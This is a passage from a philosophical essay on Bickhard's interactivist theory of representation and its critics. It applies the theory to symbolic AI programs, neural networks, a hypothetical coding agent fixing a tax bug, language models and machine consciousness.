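He also gives a counterexample. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer used simulated evolution to produce an agent, controlled by a small neural network, that moves sideways beneath falling objects, catching circles and avoiding diamonds. Beer found no internal states that occurred systematically and exclusively with circles or with diamonds, and concluded that the agent has no representations. Yet patterns of activity that lead to catching and avoiding compete until the agent commits to one, and either action can fail. These patterns seem to meet Bickhard's conditions for indications.

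Gładziejewski argues that detecting errors does not show that a system has representations. A failed action reveals a false representation only if a representation guided the action. Otherwise, the system has detected a purely practical error. He imagines three people crossing an unfamiliar city, one following a local guide, another a trail of little red balls, and the third a map. All three can notice that they have failed to arrive, but only the third can conclude that a representation was wrong. When the map does guide her successfully, it does so because its structure resembles that of the city. Gładziejewski therefore proposes that a representation must guide action, and that its success in doing so must depend on a structural similarity to what it represents.

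Interactivists have replied that he begs the question by taking from Ramsey a conception of representation that Bickhard has argued is impossible, and then criticising interactivism for not fitting it. The reply works fairly well against Beer's agent, which is a counterexample only if one already accepts that the agent represents nothing. Bickhard's *Interactivism* maintains instead that any model of an agent that selects its interactions includes primitive representation, even if the model's author argues against representation.

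The reply is less convincing against the complaint that indications explain nothing extra, because that complaint does not depend on correspondence. An interactivist can answer that "representation" at this level only means being about the surroundings and being true or false. The disagreement is then close to the verbal dispute about "schmepresentations". Gładziejewski's theory also weakens Bickhard's claim that only interactivism can account for detectable error. The walker with the map discovers her error through a failed action, just as Bickhard's system does. Bickhard could object that she must already understand the map, but Gładziejewski means internal models that nobody reads. His example is a model of the body that the brain uses to control movement. The brain compares the model's predictions with feedback from the senses.

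Bielecka and Miłkowski use detectable error as part of their defence of mental representation, but they assume that the mind is computational. They argue that false representations explain why reasonable people fail. For example, Alice waits for a bus that was cancelled the day before, and her waiting makes sense only because she has a false belief about the bus. They also argue that learning from mistakes requires representation, even when the learner is unaware of it, because learning improves the representation's accuracy.

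Bielecka and Miłkowski set a stricter test than Bickhard's for detecting representational error. They deny that the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, represents anything, because it responds to deviations in speed but cannot register that its own measurement is inaccurate. A more advanced controller could compare two independent speed indicators and respond when they disagreed. Bickhard's minimal system would probably fail this test, because it registers that S120 has failed but has no second source against which to check the indication.

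## What does the argument say about AI, from symbol programs to language models?

Bickhard's argument implies that the symbols in an ordinary AI program mean nothing to the program, however well it performs. In their 1995 book, Bickhard and Terveen also predicted that research treating such symbols as the basis of mind would reach an impasse. The abilities of AI systems in 2026 count against parts of that prediction, but they do not show whether the systems have any content of their own.

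### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, proposed that being a physical symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Such a system is a machine that holds structures of symbols and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy them. A program that rearranges equations is a simple example.

Newell and Simon saw that symbols must also be about something. They said that an expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it (quoted in Rutgers University's *Lecture 2 Quotes*). This fits a memory address well, since a computer can use it to read or change what is stored there. Dogs aren't stored in memory, so for the string "DOG" to designate them, the machine's behaviour has to depend on dogs in some other way, perhaps through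 a camera. Bickhard and Terveen regard that dependence as one more correspondence. In their view, the string's content comes from the programmers, who know what it is for. They predicted that no amount of symbol processing would give the machine content of its own.

The definition is better than this criticism suggests, because it does not mention an observer and, like Bickhard's own theory, is based on what the machine can do. But it does not allow for error. If a fox sets off the machine's "DOG" behaviour, that behaviour depends on the fox, so by the definition "DOG" designates the fox. In his 1993 paper, Bickhard called "naive" the claims by Newell and his colleagues that they had captured representation.

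### SOAR and Cyc

Newell developed the program SOAR with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the 1980s. SOAR treats every task as a search through a "problem space", a set of possible states with operators that lead from one to another. In a sliding-tile puzzle, the states are arrangements of the tiles and the operators are moves. When SOAR has no rule for choosing an operator, it creates a subgoal, searches for an answer and stores the result as a new rule, which it can use the next time without searching. Its designers called this chunking and hoped it would be a general mechanism of learning.

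Bickhard and Terveen argue that SOAR's states and operators got their content from the people who wrote them, and that chunking only combines conditions SOAR can already express. They therefore expected SOAR to get faster at searching the spaces it was given, but never to create a fundamentally new kind of representation. Fodor raised the same problem about learning basic concepts.

Some programs of the period seem to do better. Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Simon used one of them, BACON, to rediscover laws of chemistry. (Shalin cites a paper on it in a 2000 review of Bickhard and Terveen's *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence* for *Minds and Machines*.) BACON searched tables of measurements for quantities that stayed constant, and it could introduce new terms to describe what it found. A follower of Bickhard would say that BACON defined its new terms from old ones that the programmers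 had supplied. That is true, but it also means that a program can make real discoveries by recombining borrowed content.

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984, and it produced the first large database of common-sense knowledge. It was still running in 2025, according to *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025). Lenat's staff wrote facts and rules into it by hand, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. The expert programs of the time failed on questions outside their narrow subjects. Lenat thought a large enough store of common sense would fix this, and that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading.

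Bickhard and Terveen argued that Cyc's terms had content only for the staff and users who understood their names. They predicted that adding more entries would not help, because linking empty symbols to each other does not give them content. Cyc never became the general learner that Lenat had hoped for. This is only weak evidence for their diagnosis, because the failure could also be explained by how slow it is to write down common sense by hand and how many exceptions it has. Language models later acquired a great deal of common-sense knowledge from text, and their designers did not have to solve the problem of content first.

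### Harnad's proposal and neural networks

Harnad hoped to ground symbols in the senses. In his scheme, a system first forms analog copies of what reaches its sensors. It then learns to detect the features that distinguish one category from another, which a neural network could do. The names of these categories are the elementary symbols, from which the system can build others. For example, a system that can pick out horses and stripes could learn from a description that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognise the first zebra it sees.

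A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network gives the desired outputs. In his 1991 paper, Bickhard accepts that trained networks differ from symbol programs. Their correspondences emerge during training, whereas convention assigns those in Morse code and a simple law of physics fixes those in the retina. But he says they are "at best correspondences, not known correspondences", except to a designer or user. A network trained to recognise horses is in the same position as the frog, because only the researcher sees both the pattern of activity and the horse.

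In Bickhard's model, the network is only a differentiator. Harnad can fairly reply that he wanted a robot that acts on its categories, not a network that only labels pictures. Bickhard would agree that action makes a difference, but he would add that the robot's content then comes from what it can expect to happen when it acts, not from the match between its internal state and horses.

### What a representing machine would need

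Bickhard thinks machine representation is possible. In his 1991 paper *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, he says that the principles are easy to build into a machine, although interesting cases would be very complex.

The paper starts from the claim that a representation's only possible function inside a system is to help select what the system does next. Bickhard adds two requirements. The selection must depend on the environment, and it must amount to an implicit claim that could be wrong from the system's own point of view. His example is nearly the same small system as in the 1993 paper, but in 1991 he treats any failure to reach the goal as showing that the claim was false. He later distinguished a false indication from a bad choice of strategy. Once a machine has representations of this kind, its designers can add encodings that borrow content from them.

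Bickhard's later work requires the machine to keep itself in existence, which the 1991 paper does not, because the later work derives the standard of correctness from processes that, like a flame, help to keep themselves going. In the Singularity Weblog interview, he says that robots "as we currently conceive them" are not like this. That qualification leaves room for an artificial system that had to maintain itself, although the interviewer reports that he rules out computers and robots whatever their physical form.

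Bickhard and Terveen also argued that the mathematics of computation is the wrong foundation for such machines. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, specifies the order of its steps but not how long they take. Interaction depends on timing, since a robot trying to catch a ball will miss if it computes the right movement too late. Engineers solve this by adding clocks and writing programs that meet deadlines. The argument therefore shows that describing a system as a Turing machine leaves out the timing that Bickhard's kind of representation needs, but not that computers cannot interact.

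### Does good performance refute the argument?

Bickhard and Terveen argued that encodingism would defeat any attempt to build or explain a mind, and that it could harm even the work of engineers who only wanted useful machines. By 2026, engineers had nevertheless built language models that could write and correct programs and answer questions on almost any subject.

These abilities refute any prediction that machines without content of their own would remain narrow and brittle, unless the machines do have such content. Bickhard could say that they have some, because present-day agents act, observe results and adjust, which a symbol program like Cyc did not do. But their designers did not have to abandon encodingism to build them, and each agent is built around a trained network of the sort that Bickhard says provides only correspondences. He also warned in 1991 that exploring blind alleys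 one at a time cannot show researchers that they are trapped among infinitely many of them. He may be right, but this makes the prediction hard to test, because a believer can dismiss any success as progress along one more alley.

A system can give correct answers without its symbols having content for the system itself. A pocket calculator gives correct sums, but its numerals mean something only to the person who reads them. Making the task harder does not by itself change this, because people can supply the meaning of a long computer program just as they supply the meaning of a sum.

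But good performance by a machine creates a difficulty for Bickhard. He objected to Dretske and teleosemantics on the grounds that content based on history makes no difference to what an animal does now. If a machine without interactive content can program skillfully, one can ask what difference interactive content makes. Bickhard must either find such content in the machine or name something the machine cannot do without it.

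### A coding agent and a failed test

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug that makes an online shop charge sales tax twice. The agent is a language model connected to tools for editing files and running programs. It changes a line of code and runs a test, which fails. It then looks for the fault in another file instead. The example is not Bickhard's, but it is a natural test of his criterion.

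There is a good case for calling this error for the system. Reading the code puts the agent into a state that favours one edit over others. Whether the edit works depends on what happens when the computer runs the code, not on what the agent has written about it. If the edit fails, the failure changes what the agent does next, with no person watching. Bickhard's minimal system does little more than this, and it does not have to learn.

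The case is stronger if the agent expected the test to pass. If it only tried the edit to see what would happen, the failure contradicts no expectation. Agents often write that a change should fix the problem, but that sentence may not reflect the internal state that selected the edit. Researchers could look for an internal state that predicts the result before the test runs, and check whether a wrong prediction changes the agent's later choices.

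One objection is that the agent learns of the failure by reading text. Programmers chose the word "FAILED" for human readers, so the agent seems to be checking encodings against encodings. But in Bickhard's model, the word does not have to mean anything to the agent, as long as it makes the agent switch strategies.

It is harder to say whose standard the agent has failed to meet. The programmers decided what counts as passing, and nothing happens to the agent if the test fails, whereas a bacterium that keeps swimming away from its food starves. Developers retrain or withdraw models that fail too often, but a standard based on this would rest on a history of selection, which Bickhard rejects. The agent therefore plausibly meets the requirements of the 1991 paper but fails the later requirement of self-maintenance.

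Even on the generous reading, the agent itself represents something modest, namely that a certain edit will lead to a passing test. This does not imply that it represents shops, customers or tax, just as Bickhard's frog does not represent flies.

### Language models and structural correspondence

A chatbot without tools has even less contact with the world. Its developers first train it to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. The training program compares each prediction with the token that comes next and adjusts the network. In a sense this is error detection without an observer, because the correction comes from the text. But the model detects its own errors only if the training program counts as part of the system, and those errors are only about which token comes next. Wu also uses language models as a test case and leaves open whether they have representations.

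Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks whether a model trained only on text could represent anything besides text. Like Gładziejewski, Williams looks for an answer in structural similarity. Abdou and colleagues found that words for similar colours tended to produce similar patterns of activity in several language models. The match between relations among the patterns and relations among the colours was modest but statistically significant.

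Williams does not think such a match is enough, because structural correspondences are as common as other kinds. This one might also be a side effect of the models using the statistics of colour words, which themselves resemble the structure of the colours. A correspondence gives a model content about the world only if the model's processing is sensitive to the internal relations and its success at some task depends on how well those relations match the world.

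There is some evidence of the required sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that when a model named the capital of Poland, it added a particular vector, or list of numbers, to its internal activity. When they added the same vector while the model processed other countries, the output tended to change from the country to its capital, for example from China to Beijing. The vector had no effect in 37% of cases.

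The condition about success is more difficult, because it depends on what the model's task is. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to state the facts, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. To identify the task, Williams follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea and looks at which outcomes training reinforced. Next-token training reinforces probable text. Developers then train many models further, towards the answers people prefer when they compare pairs. If those people prefer true answers because they are true, this stage gives some support to the view that the model's task concerns the world.

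This theory is more careful than the correspondence theories Bickhard attacked in 1991, because it requires the system to use the correspondence. It still does not meet his demand for system-detectable error. In the Kraków case, the model could be wrong about Poland's capital and have no way to detect the error. If it could search the web and revise its answer, it would come closer to the coding agent. Williams could reply that the model's answer is false whether or not the model can find this out.

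### Metabolism and consciousness

Bishop and Nasuto also draw on Bickhard in *From Maps to Metabolism* (November 2026), a paper about machine consciousness. They argue that no system is conscious merely because it carries out the right computation. In their view, a computation is a description that someone applies to a physical process, as a map describes a territory. They argue that consciousness depends on the process itself, and in particular on metabolism, through which a living thing continually produces and repairs its own parts. They use Bickhard to explain why a living thing has standards of its own. Hunger matters to an animal, they argue, because the animal has a stake in staying alive.

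Bishop and Nasuto go beyond Bickhard in several ways. His argument against encodingism is about representation and establishes nothing about consciousness. He also describes his minimal system as a functional organisation that is easy to design, and compares its indications to pointers in a computer program, whereas Bishop and Nasuto deny that computation could ever provide the standard of correctness. They also adopt a much stricter condition from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that a living system produces its own organisation in a closed loop. On their account, a system either has this closure or lacks it completely. Bickhard's theory starts with a much simpler case, a candle flame, which helps to maintain itself but does not make its own wax or wick.

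Bishop and Nasuto consider an objection from Ryota Kanai, who accepts that labels such as "1" and "0" depend on an observer but points out that the causes and effects inside a machine do not. In Kanai's words, "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." Bishop and Nasuto answer that "the right causal organisation" is still an abstract type, and that someone has to decide which systems belong to it. This answer seems to prove too much, because metabolism is also a type, shared by bacteria and whales, and Bishop and Nasuto do not think it depends on an observer. Their better reply is that two systems could have the same causal organisation although only one of them has anything at stake. That is close to Bickhard's later view, and it would exclude the coding agent but not every artificial system. Bishop and Nasuto explicitly leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness.
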